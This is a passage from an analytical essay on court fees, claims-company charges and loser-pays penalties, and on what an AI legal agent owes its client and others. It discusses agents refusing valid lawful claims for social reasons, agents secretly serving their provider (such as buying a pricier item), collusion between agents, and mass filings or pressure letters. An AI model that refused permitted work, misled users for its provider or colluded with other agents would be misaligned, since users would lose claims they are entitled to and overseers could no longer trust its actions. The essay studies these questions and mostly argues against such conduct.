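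Lord Reed's most interesting criticism was of the government's economic assumption that a claim benefits only the people involved in it. He replied that employers respect workers' rights partly because workers can sue, and that a ruling in one case guides thousands of other people. In Shavell's terms, the government had treated the deterrence benefit as zero. The judges didn't work out how many claims would be best for society, but they were right that no government can set a sensible fee while ignoring this benefit.

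### A charge on claims companies

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms without going to court. Consumers have never had to pay, but the firm normally paid £650 for each case, even if it had done nothing wrong. A claims company could therefore pressure a bank by filing weak complaints in bulk, much as lawyers did to companies in mass arbitration. Legal Futures' *Lawyers and CMCs face £250 fee to complain to Financial Ombudsman* quotes the government's concern that claims companies could "weaponise" these fees.

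In April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging law firms and claims companies £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. They get £175 back if the complaint succeeds. If it fails, the financial firm pays £475 instead of £650 (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2025). Consumers who complain on their own still pay nothing.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* (2026) gives the results for the first year, excluding complaints about motor finance:

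| | Year before the charge | First year of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints through representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Complaints directly from consumers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Success rate with a representative | 25% | 37% |
| Success rate without one | 35% | 30% |

Complaints through representatives fell by 92 per cent, and their quality improved. Claims companies abandoned 19 per cent of their cases in the year before the charge and 1 per cent in the year after. Only 43 companies had to pay, and another 443 stayed within their ten free cases.

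But the charge also removed many good complaints. If the success rates apply to all the cases in the table, representatives brought about 21,300 successful complaints in the year before the charge and about 2,600 in the year after. The 78,000 complaints that disappeared would have had a success rate of about 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent average before the charge. Successful complaints fell by about 88 per cent, somewhat less than the 93 per cent fall in unsuccessful ones.

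The ombudsman says that access to justice doesn't seem to have suffered, partly because more people now complain directly. But direct complaints rose by only about 21,700, which would replace 28 per cent of the missing complaints even if all the extra complainants would otherwise have used a claims company. The ombudsman's surveys found that about 7 per cent of adults had ever complained to it, both before and after the charge, but a change in complaints over one year would hardly affect a lifetime figure.

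These results are provisional. The success rates for the first year cover only nine months, and 38 per cent of that year's cases from representatives were still open. Companies may have rushed to file before the charge began, which would exaggerate the fall. The ombudsman introduced a new form that requires more evidence at the start, and this probably improved quality too.

Even with the refund, the charge affects small claims most. Suppose a claims company keeps 30 per cent of what its client wins. On a £1,000 complaint, it gains £225 after the charge if it wins and loses £250 if it doesn't, so it needs a success rate of about 53 per cent to break even. On a £5,000 complaint, it needs about 15 per cent. A £200 complaint isn't worth bringing even if it is certain to succeed, because the company's £60 share is less than the £75 it pays after the refund. Representatives told the ombudsman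 that they were dropping low-value cases and choosing those most likely to succeed.

This kind of charge would work well for AI systems that find or run claims, because a company that loses £250 on each failed complaint has good reason to spend a few pounds on an AI check before filing. But somebody who writes a complaint with a chatbot still counts as a direct complainant and pays nothing. A claims company could therefore avoid the charge by selling its customers an AI drafting assistant instead of representing them. It could also set up 100 small companies to get 1,000 free cases, unless the ombudsman treated them as one.

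### Penalties for weak claims

A penalty for losing can separate sound claims from weak ones better than a filing fee can. In the example at the start of this section, a $500 penalty would cost the sound claimant $50 on average and the weak claimant $450. After the penalty and the $200 cost of suing, the sound claimant would still expect to gain $20, while the weak claimant would expect to lose $50.

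More generally, suppose a claimant spends c on a claim, wins A or pays a penalty of F, and has a probability p of winning. Suing is worthwhile if

p > (c + F) / (A + F)

This matters more when AI makes claims very cheap to bring. If c falls to $20 and there is no penalty, anyone with more than a 0.3 per cent chance of winning $6,000 can expect to gain by suing. If losers pay a quarter of what they claimed, the threshold rises to about 20 per cent. For a $300 claim it is about 25 per cent, so most sound small claims would still be worth bringing. A penalty linked to the size of the claim could therefore screen out weak claims, as high costs once did, without the same bias against small ones.

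*Optimal Awards and Penalties when the Probability of Prevailing Varies among Plaintiffs* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1996) analyzes penalties for claimants who lose. These penalties reduce the number of suits, which would normally make defendants less careful, but courts can make up for this by awarding more to claimants who win. In the model, this combination deters harm as well as the ordinary rule does, with less spent on litigation.

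Penalising every loser is unfair to people with good but uncertain cases. A $1,000 penalty on every loser would cost someone with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300 on average. Bebchuk and Chang (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, suggest taking into account how badly the claimant lost. Suppose the penalty applied only to claims the judge considered very weak, and judges put 80 per cent of truly weak claims and 5 per cent of sound ones in that group. It would then cost weak claimants $800 on average and sound ones $50.

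Rule 11 of the American federal courts is the closest existing rule. Anyone who signs a court paper, including a litigant without a lawyer, confirms after a reasonable inquiry that it has a legal basis and that the facts have some support. Judges had to penalise violations between 1983 and 1993, but can now choose whether to do so. If the defendant asks for sanctions, the claimant can avoid them by withdrawing the paper within 21 days. This spares people who made an honest mistake, but it also lets someone file a bad claim, ask for $180 to drop it, and withdraw it if the defendant refuses.

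British employment tribunals have a similar power to make people pay costs if they behave vexatiously or unreasonably. They already had this power when the government introduced its fees, and using it more often would have been a better-targeted way to discourage weak claims.

Loser-pays rules are simpler than sanctions because the judge doesn't have to decide how bad the claim was. Florida used one for medical malpractice cases between 1980 and 1985. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) found that patients won more often at trial under the rule and received larger awards and settlements. This suggests that weaker claims dropped out. But the rule also gives defendants more to lose, so they may pay larger settlements even if the claims are no better.

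### Claimants with no money

A penalty has little effect on somebody who can't pay it. If a claimant with a 10 per cent chance of winning has only $50 that a court can take, the penalty costs them at most $45 on average, whatever sum the judge orders. Florida's law didn't apply to insolvent claimants. Claimants can also arrange to have no money that a court can take, as some patent assertion entities do by putting each patent in a separate company.

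Courts could make claimants put up the money in advance. This would stop poor people from bringing strong claims as well as weak ones. A tenant who needs a $900 deposit back to pay the next landlord may not have $225 to leave with a court for two months. Prisoners are unusual because the authorities control their accounts and can collect the fee in instalments.

Insurance might help. To cover a $225 penalty, an insurer could charge about $23 plus its own costs for a tenant with a 90 per cent chance of winning, but more than $200 for one with a 10 per cent chance. Assessing a small claim has usually cost too much to make this worthwhile, but AI could lower that cost. The insurer would need to forecast the outcome without simply accepting the tenant's story, and current models can't be relied on to do that.

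Penalties are easier to collect from the company that runs an AI legal agent than from its clients. A company that brings 10,000 claims a year has to take each penalty into account, and it can spread the cost of bad luck across all its clients. The court would need to make sure the company had enough money or insurance to cover penalties before the company started filing.

### Choosing between the tools

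| Tool | Whom it deters | What the court must know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | People with small claims or little money | Almost nothing | British tribunal claims fell by two-thirds and were no more likely to succeed |
| Fee that rises with volume | Frequent filers, unless they use several names | Who is really behind each claim | Contra Costa County has one, but there seems to be no study of its effects |
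| Charge on the intermediary | Companies with small or doubtful claims | Who brought the claim, and whether it succeeded | The ombudsman's success rate for these cases rose, but most good ones disappeared too |
| Penalty based on merit | People with weak claims and money to lose | How weak the claim was | Economic models support it, and Florida's results are encouraging |
| More court capacity | Nobody, and shorter waits may attract claims | How many more claims to expect | The queue model predicts much shorter waits, but not better claims |

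Shavell's ideal fee isn't in the table because it requires the state to know how much harm each kind of suit prevents. A court can use the other tools with less information, but it can still get the price badly wrong. The British government greatly underestimated how many people its tribunal fees would deter, so it expected the fees to recover a third of the tribunals' costs.

For claim-finding companies, a refundable charge seems the best first step. It should be a percentage of the sum claimed instead of a fixed £250, so that a sound £200 complaint is still worth bringing. Courts would have to stop companies from exaggerating claims to attract larger settlements, but a percentage charge would make exaggeration more expensive. For individuals, a small filing fee with generous waivers and a penalty only for very weak claims would do less damage than high fees for everyone.

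Courts will still need more capacity if many of the new claims are good. Schmitz and colleagues point out that governments can introduce fees and other barriers much faster than they can hire staff or redesign a service. So a government that waits until its courts are full will probably choose a flat fee, even though that is the tool most likely to stop a worker from claiming £500 in unpaid wages.

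## What an AI legal agent owes its client and other people

Governments often set court fees badly and take years to correct them. Meanwhile, people will ask AI legal agents to bring lawful claims that are cheap to bring but may cost everyone else more than they are worth. An agent's training shapes how it responds to these requests, even if its developers never think about lawsuits. Developers could train it to do whatever the client lawfully wants, or to hold back in some cases for the sake of other people.

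### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains the distinction between direct and social alignment in detail. A directly aligned system does what its principal wants, even when this harms other people, while a socially aligned system also gives proper weight to those people's interests.

Direct alignment takes three steps: working out what the principal wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. A legal agent can easily fail at the first step. Suppose a tenant tells an agent to make the landlord pay, and the agent sues for $2,700. If the tenant wanted $900 by the end of the month and a good reference, the agent has pursued the wrong goal, however good its legal work is.

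People also care how others fare. Korinek and Balwit imagine that someone called Mark builds a system to keep people on a social network, and it makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed to serve his own goals, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he knows and carries on, it is a failure of social alignment. Similarly, some tenants would drop a claim if they knew that the landlord was seriously ill. An agent that had this information and didn't mention it would serve those tenants badly.

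Social alignment is harder to define because somebody has to say what society wants. An economist could add up everyone's gains and losses, or look only at how the worst-off person fares. Suppose a claim moves $300 from a shop owner to a low-paid worker, and the two sides and the court together spend $200 on it. Total wealth falls by $200, but the worst-off person may well have gained. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no way of combining people's preferences, except letting one person dictate, is sure to produce a complete and consistent ranking.

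Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which covers only the choices people generally agree on. A system violates social alignment only if it goes against one of these. For example, a company's AI may do a competitor a lot of harm by taking its customers. The system can still be socially aligned, because society has broadly agreed to let companies compete within the law.

This makes social alignment much less demanding than it sounds. Nearly everyone agrees that a firm should repay customers it has cheated and that nobody should invent evidence. People disagree about whether a tenant should give up a valid $300 claim to save a judge's time, so an agent that brings the claim isn't clearly misaligned. But Korinek and Balwit also warn that existing norms may not cover new harms that AI makes possible. Thousands of lawful claims arriving at one court on the same day could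 be such a harm.

### More than one user to consider

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a relationship between an assistant, its user, its developer and society. It argues that the assistant has to respond appropriately to the competing claims of the other three, under principles, including laws, that come from fair public deliberation.

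Listing the developer separately is useful because the developer has its own interests. A legal agent could favour its client over society by demanding money that nobody owes. It could favour its developer over its client by settling too early to earn the developer a commission. It could also fail by favouring society over its client, refusing a worker's valid wage claim to reduce the courts' workload.

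*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that making one agent serve one person well is too narrow a goal because it leaves out harm to third parties. For example, an agent that faithfully runs an online shop for its owner might charge some customers unfair prices. Kolt points out that the law already has ways to deal with divided loyalties. A trustee, for instance, may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. Kolt leaves open whose interests an AI agent should serve.

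This problem is especially acute for AI companies. A law firm normally can't act for both a tenant and a landlord in the same dispute, but a chatbot may write letters for both. Treating them impartially, as a trustee would, isn't much use to either, because each wants an agent that takes their side.

### Full loyalty within the law

The American law professor Monroe Freedman gave a classic defence of zealous advocacy in his 1975 book *Lawyers' Ethics in an Adversary System*. He argued that clients tell their lawyers the truth only if they trust them, so a lawyer who judges clients instead of helping them will lose the trust needed to help anyone.

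Charles Fried's 1976 article *The Lawyer as Friend* compares a lawyer to a friend, who can put one person's interests ahead of other people's without doing anything wrong. Fried argues that a lawyer may help a client escape a fair debt when the time limit for suing has passed, though the lawyer must not lie or cheat. If the result is unjust, he blames the time limit, which the legislature can change.

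An AI legal agent built on this view would press every lawful advantage for its client and leave courts and legislatures to set the limits. This approach has the great merit of clarity, and it would give a committed advocate to people who have never been able to afford a lawyer.

But the comparison with a friend is weaker for AI. A friend has time to help only a few people, so their partiality does little harm to strangers. An AI system can be partial to 10,000 people at once, all with claims against the same landlord or in the same court.

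### Loyalty with legal duties

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents should be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Human agents already have a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and the paper proposes building a similar limit into AI.

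Their main concern is with high-stakes uses, such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Applying the idea to a dispute over a deposit extends it. The most relevant duty in such a dispute is a lawyer's duty not to bring frivolous claims. Rule 3.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules requires a lawyer to have a basis in law and fact for a claim, though this can include an honest argument for changing the law. A claim isn't frivolous just because it will probably lose, so a client with a 10 per cent chance of winning can still sue.

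An agent with these duties checks whether a claim has a basis before filing it, even if nobody would notice that it hadn't, but an agent with full loyalty to its client is more likely to file whatever it can get away with and wait for the other side to object. This difference matters a lot if the other side is a debtor who never replies.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to people who represent themselves, but it covers only what they submit to a court, not their letters demanding money. Lawyers have a separate professional duty not to knowingly make false statements to others, which also covers such letters. Developers who want an agent to behave like a good lawyer would therefore have to give it lawyers' duties as well as those that already bind its users.

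### Discretion to refuse lawful claims

Some legal scholars want lawyers to use more judgement. In *The Practice of Justice* (1998), William Simon argues that lawyers should do whatever seems most likely to promote justice in each case. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), David Luban accepts zealous advocacy for people accused of crimes, because the state is so much more powerful than they are, but finds the usual excuses for it much weaker in most civil disputes. He argues that a lawyer whose client wants to do something lawful but wrong should try to talk the client out of it, and may refuse to help.

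Neither of them asks lawyers to minimise the total cost of harm, precautions and litigation, as Shavell would. A lawyer who cares about justice will often bring a valid claim that doesn't benefit society, because the client has a right to the money, while a lawyer who cares about social cost might refuse it. Developers who say an agent should "consider society" need to decide whether they mean justice or social cost.

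### Loyalty with fees

Economists would generally keep the agent loyal to its client and change what it costs to sue. If a claim costs the court $200, the state can charge the client $200, and the client can decide whether the claim is still worth bringing. The agent needs only the amount of the fee and doesn't have to judge whether the claim is good for society.

How well this works depends on how well the fees are set. A government can easily charge too much and drive out good claims, as happened with the British tribunal fees. Where there is no fee, as with a demand letter, an agent that relies on prices has no reason to hold back.

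### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's aims, but benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of its published rules and applicable instructions from the company, developers and users. This approach is fairly close to loyalty within set limits.

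Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more room for discretion. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to be helpful to the people it works for "as well as to society", while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. A valid claim that wastes a court's time isn't obviously helpful to society, even though pursuing it isn't unsafe, unethical or deceptive.

Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* prohibits customers from using its AI services in ways that can "inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Read literally, this would ban every successful lawsuit, since the loser has to pay. Microsoft presumably means wrongful harm, but someone still has to decide whether a particular lawsuit is wrongful.

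These passages are too general for an agent to use when deciding what to do about a $300 claim. Applying the four answers to the same cases makes their differences easier to see.

### Four test claims

Each year, a gym charges 5,000 departing members a $300 fee that their contracts don't allow. One member asks an agent to get the money back.

A carpet cleaner accidentally ruined a client's $300 rug in the week before retiring. The client has a valid claim, but the cleaner will never clean another rug, and no other cleaner will hear about the case.

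A landlord returned a tenant's whole deposit on time. The tenant asks an AI legal agent to write a letter demanding another $180, having worked out that a lawyer would charge the landlord $200 to reply.

If an electricity company overcharged 10,000 customers by $50 each because of a single billing error, an agent could file all 10,000 claims in one court in one day.

| | Full loyalty | Legal duties | Discretion | Loyalty with fees |
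|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gym | Brings the claim | Brings it | Brings it, especially if it knows about the other members | Brings it unless the fee is too high |
| The rug | Brings it | Brings it | Depends on whether it weighs justice or social cost | Brings it unless the fee is too high |
| The second deposit | Won't lie, but may look for a lawful way to apply pressure | Refuses | Refuses | May send the letter, because there is no fee for letters |
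| The overcharge | Files them all | Checks them, then files them all | May start with a few test cases | Files them all unless fees rise with volume |

All four answers favour the gym claim, at least if fees are reasonable. They mostly weigh against the second deposit claim, since the tenant isn't owed anything. The letter would have to falsely imply that the landlord owed money. If it truthfully said that the landlord owed nothing but would save $20 by paying, it would give the landlord good evidence of an abuse.

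The claim over the rug is harder to discourage. A penalty for losing wouldn't discourage it, because the client will win, and neither would a filing fee that the cleaner has to repay. A fee that the client can't get back would discourage it, but it would also discourage the gym member, whose claim is for the same amount. A legislature could charge different fees for different kinds of claim, but no court is likely to recognise accidents by people about to retire as a separate kind.

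The overcharge shows that good behaviour by each agent, or in each case, doesn't guarantee a good result overall. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment generally doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups of them. He gives the example of filings, which cheap AI could multiply until they overwhelm institutions built for human effort.

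Suppose the court can process 250 claims a day and normally gets 200. Someone who files just after the 10,000 claims arrive waits 40 working days. The court needs 200 working days to clear the backlog, and in that time about 40,000 other people file claims and wait an average of 20 working days each.

The agent could avoid delaying anyone else by filing only 50 claims a day, which would use the court's spare capacity. But the last of its clients would then wait 200 days. The total amount of waiting would be the same, because the court would do the same work in the same time, but the delay would fall on the agent's 10,000 clients instead of 40,000 strangers.

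The agent can reduce the total only by bringing fewer cases. It could send the company one letter about the error, then bring ten test cases if the company refuses to pay. This would usually suit the clients too, so even a fully loyal agent should consider it, as long as no client misses the deadline to sue while waiting.

### Agents can't observe deterrence

An agent that weighs social cost has to know whether a claim will change anyone's behaviour. The gym member and the rug's owner both say a business owes them $300. The agent might discover that the cleaner has retired, but it usually can't tell how a business will respond to a claim or who else will hear about it.

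Even with perfect information about the gym, the agent couldn't tell how much one claim deters, because that depends on how many other members claim. Suppose the gym repays everyone who claims, and each claim costs it $400 to handle. It gains $300 from each member who doesn't claim and loses $400 on each one who does, so the fee stays profitable until about 43 per cent of members claim. If only a few members are claiming, one more makes no difference, and an agent that judged each claim separately would refuse them all. If half the members claimed, the gym would lose money and should drop the fee.

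This is the reverse of the overcharge case, in which each claim does little harm but all of them together do a lot. An agent can't judge whether a claim is useful without knowing what other agents will do. Großmann argues that judging a system by its consequences requires an accurate model of the world, which is practically impossible to obtain in open environments.

An agent might still do better by roughly judging which claims benefit society than by not judging at all. Suppose 1,000 people each have a valid $300 claim. Bringing 300 of these claims would do $1,000 of good each by deterring harm, and bringing the other 700 would waste $400 each. If an agent brings them all, society gains $20,000. If it judges 70 per cent of each kind correctly and refuses the claims it thinks are wasteful, society gains $126,000. It would need to be right only about 52 per cent of the time to do better than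 bringing them all.

But if each useful claim did $3,000 worth of good, the agent would need an accuracy of about 76 per cent. So it can't tell whether its judgement is good enough without knowing the value of deterrence, which is what economists find hardest to measure. At 70 per cent accuracy, the agent would also turn away 580 people with valid claims, including 90 whose claims would have helped others.

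The company that runs the agent could notice patterns that the agent can't see in one conversation, such as 300 users complaining about the same gym in a month. It would have to protect what each user said in confidence. A pattern like this is a good reason to help people more, for example by telling them that a regulator accepts complaints, but rarely a good reason to refuse anyone.

### Who decides which lawful claims to allow

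A legislature makes a public decision when it gives tenants a right to their deposits. An unelected developer partly reverses that decision if it trains its agent to refuse some claims for those deposits. Korinek and Balwit point out that even a well-meaning operator who misreads society's preferences would in effect become a dictator.

O'Keefe and colleagues give a similar reason for aligning AI with the law instead of with values its developers choose. The law is imperfect, but in a republic it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. It is also easier to look up than ethics, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim following the law is always enough.

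*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, because both interpret general rules in new situations and may act against the public's wishes. But a judge who rejects a claim gives reasons, and the claimant can often appeal. Someone whose chatbot declines to help may not realise they had a good claim.

Human lawyers also turn people away, usually without much harm, because another lawyer may take the case. But under the "cab-rank rule", English barristers generally have to take a case in their field if they are available and the client will pay a proper fee, whatever they think of the client. A rule like this seems more justified for AI than for barristers, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and each model is likely to give thousands of people the same answer.

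Supporters of discretion can fairly reply that legislatures wrote many of today's rules when most eligible people didn't claim, so they never decided what should happen if everyone did. A developer that helps every user bring every lawful claim also changes how those rules work, so it can't avoid responsibility by calling itself neutral.

Still, the legislature can respond to a visible surge in claims by lowering a penalty or changing a fee. If agents quietly refuse claims instead, nobody finds out that the rule needs changing, and it stays as it is.

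### Restraint on one side only

Discretion can also be unfair if only one side's agent uses it. In the earlier contest model of litigation, a tenant and a landlord fighting over $900 each spend $225. Suppose each agent could instead hold back and spend only $50, to spare the other side and the court. The table shows what each side could expect to end up with after its own costs.

| | Tenant | Landlord |
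|---|---|---|
| Neither agent holds back | $225 | $225 |
| Only the tenant's agent holds back | $162 | $526 |
| Both agents hold back | $400 | $400 |

Restraint benefits both clients if both agents hold back, but it hurts a client whose agent does so alone. If both hold back, each side's chance of winning is still 50 per cent and each saves $175. If only the tenant's agent holds back, the landlord's best response is to spend about $162, and the tenant's chance of winning falls from 50 to 24 per cent.

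This is a strong argument for rules that apply to both sides, such as page limits. Without such rules, an agent could offer to keep its documents short if the other side does the same. A company that supplies both agents could easily arrange this, but it could also get them to settle on terms that suit the company. Kolt mentions collusion between agents as one of the problems policymakers will have to address.

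Businesses would probably have the advantage, because a chatbot for the general public is likely to come with its developer's ideas about what is good for society, while a large landlord can pay for a system that follows instructions more closely.

### Switching to a less scrupulous agent

Clients who don't like an agent's legal limits can look for another agent. O'Keefe and colleagues describe each built-in legal constraint as a tax on what the principal wants, and expect healthy demand for agents without such constraints. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that malicious users can also get models that haven't been through safety training. Running such a model often takes suitable hardware and some technical skill, which is a bigger obstacle for an individual tenant than for a company that brings claims in bulk.

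Refusals can still do some good. Many people with a bad claim don't know that it is bad, and they may be glad to find out before they spend money on it. The tenant who wants a second deposit knows the claim is bad and is more likely to switch to another agent.

Refusing to bring weak claims could even attract clients to an agent. In the earlier example based on Bebchuk's model, a defendant offers $4,000 to settle if every claimant is genuine, but only $1,500 if two in ten are bluffing. If defendants learned that one agent never bluffed, its clients could get the higher offer, which would give people with sound claims a selfish reason to choose it. This would work much better if providers had to publish their results, because defendants would need to know which agent they were dealing with and how its past claims had turned out.

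An agent that refuses valid claims because of their social cost gets no similar reward. Dropping the rug claim doesn't make the gym claim any more believable. The people it turns away will go elsewhere, and the agent will lose business without preventing many lawsuits. Competition may therefore support a duty to check whether claims are sound, but it will probably erode any discretion to refuse sound ones.

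### The provider's own interests

A human agent who puts their own interests ahead of the principal's breaks a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai worry that an AI agent could instead be loyal to the company that deploys it. In their example, a shopping agent finds the same item for $425 and $450. It buys the $450 one because the company has a deal with the seller, and the user never learns about the lower price.

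*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes a legal duty for companies that develop or deploy agents, especially in high-stakes areas. The companies would have to act in their users' best interests within the task the user has delegated, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. The paper argues that disclosure isn't enough, because users can't see the options an agent rejected and may have no better agent to choose.

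The United States has no such requirement for AI agents in general. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed an AI AGENT Act that would bar agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft in August, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

Legal claims create conflicts of interest for an agent's provider. A provider might earn $20 a month from a tenant and $2 million a year from the property company holding the tenant's deposit. The provider could train its agent to be slightly more pessimistic about claims against landlords, and the tenant couldn't tell. If the provider also let the agent refuse claims for the good of society, it would have a respectable excuse for every refusal. This seems to me the most serious practical objection to giving agents this discretion.

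A duty of loyalty to the client wouldn't protect the defendant or the court. It could even stop a provider from training its agent to consider their interests, depending on how judges read it. A workable law would have to make clear that loyalty doesn't require a provider to help with baseless claims or false statements.

### Duties that most positions share

Supporters of all four answers could accept several modest duties, the first of which is to be honest about a claim's chances. A client who doesn't know that a claim is weak can't make a sensible decision about it, so an agent that exaggerates the chances isn't being loyal. It should tell the client the claim's main weakness before it drafts anything. Current models can't be relied on to do this, because they tend to accept the client's version of events.

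An agent should also tell the client briefly how the claim is likely to burden other people. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers raise moral, economic and social considerations when they give advice. In the rug case, the agent might mention that the cleaner has retired and would have to spend a day on the case. This leaves the client free to go ahead, and it serves clients who care about such things. The agent should mention benefits as well, such as the chance that a claim against the gym will help other members, because advice that covered only the burdens would be biased against suing.

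An agent shouldn't invent cases or facts, and it should check whatever it easily can, such as the date the landlord returned the deposit. Accuracy protects the client, as well as defendants and judges, who would otherwise have to find the mistakes themselves.

The agent shouldn't file anything until the client has decided to sue. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand to be necessary for the task. A tenant who asks for help getting a deposit back has probably authorised a polite letter, but not a lawsuit, which costs money and may lead the landlord to countersue over a broken door. Under the model rules, the client also decides whether to accept a settlement.

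Ticking a box at sign-up wouldn't be enough, because nobody can weigh the odds of a claim that the agent hasn't found yet. In the overcharge case, the agent would have to ask each of the 10,000 people. That would slow it down a little, and some of them would say they had already received a refund.

Agents should tell the other side who is making the claim. Riedl and Desai note that agency law protects third parties partly by encouraging agents to disclose whom they represent. A letter that names the client and the company behind the agent, and states the basic facts, lets an honest defendant check the claim quickly. Naming the company also makes it easier to see when it is behind thousands of letters.

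The provider has to take on some duties, because an agent in a single conversation can't see the others. Kolt points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of their actions. A provider could use such records to notice that its agents are about to send a court 10,000 claims, and warn the court. Großmann likewise wants developers and institutions to coordinate directly when agents start to overwhelm a public service. The court might then accept one joint case or ask for the data in a form that its own software can read.

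### What remains disputed

The main disagreement is about valid claims that do more harm than good. Someone who cares most about rights will want the agent to bring the rug claim, while someone who cares most about total costs will want it to refuse. For individual claims, I find the case against refusing stronger, because the agent knows too little about deterrence and its provider has too many reasons to misuse a power to refuse. That could change if agents became much better at predicting the effects of a claim and outsiders could check their refusals.

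People will also disagree about claims that are barely arguable. Rule 3.1 allows an honest argument for changing the law, and some good rules started out as arguments that most lawyers thought hopeless. But an argument worth making once in a test case may be a nuisance when an agent makes it 10,000 times. A limit on repeating an argument after courts have rejected it would partly solve this problem, though somebody would have to decide when the courts had settled the matter.

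It is also unclear who should wait when a court is full. An agent can put its clients ahead of 40,000 other people by filing all their claims at once, or behind them by filing slowly. Neither reduces the total wait, so the question is one of fairness, and courts should probably set one rule for everyone.

Even telling clients honestly how their claims burden other people could be a mistake. Many people with good claims already give up because they dislike conflict. If an agent reminds them that the landlord will have to spend a morning on the case, the most considerate people may drop their claims while the most selfish carry on. Researchers could test this by showing the reminder to a random half of clients, then comparing the two halves on who goes ahead and how strong their claims are.
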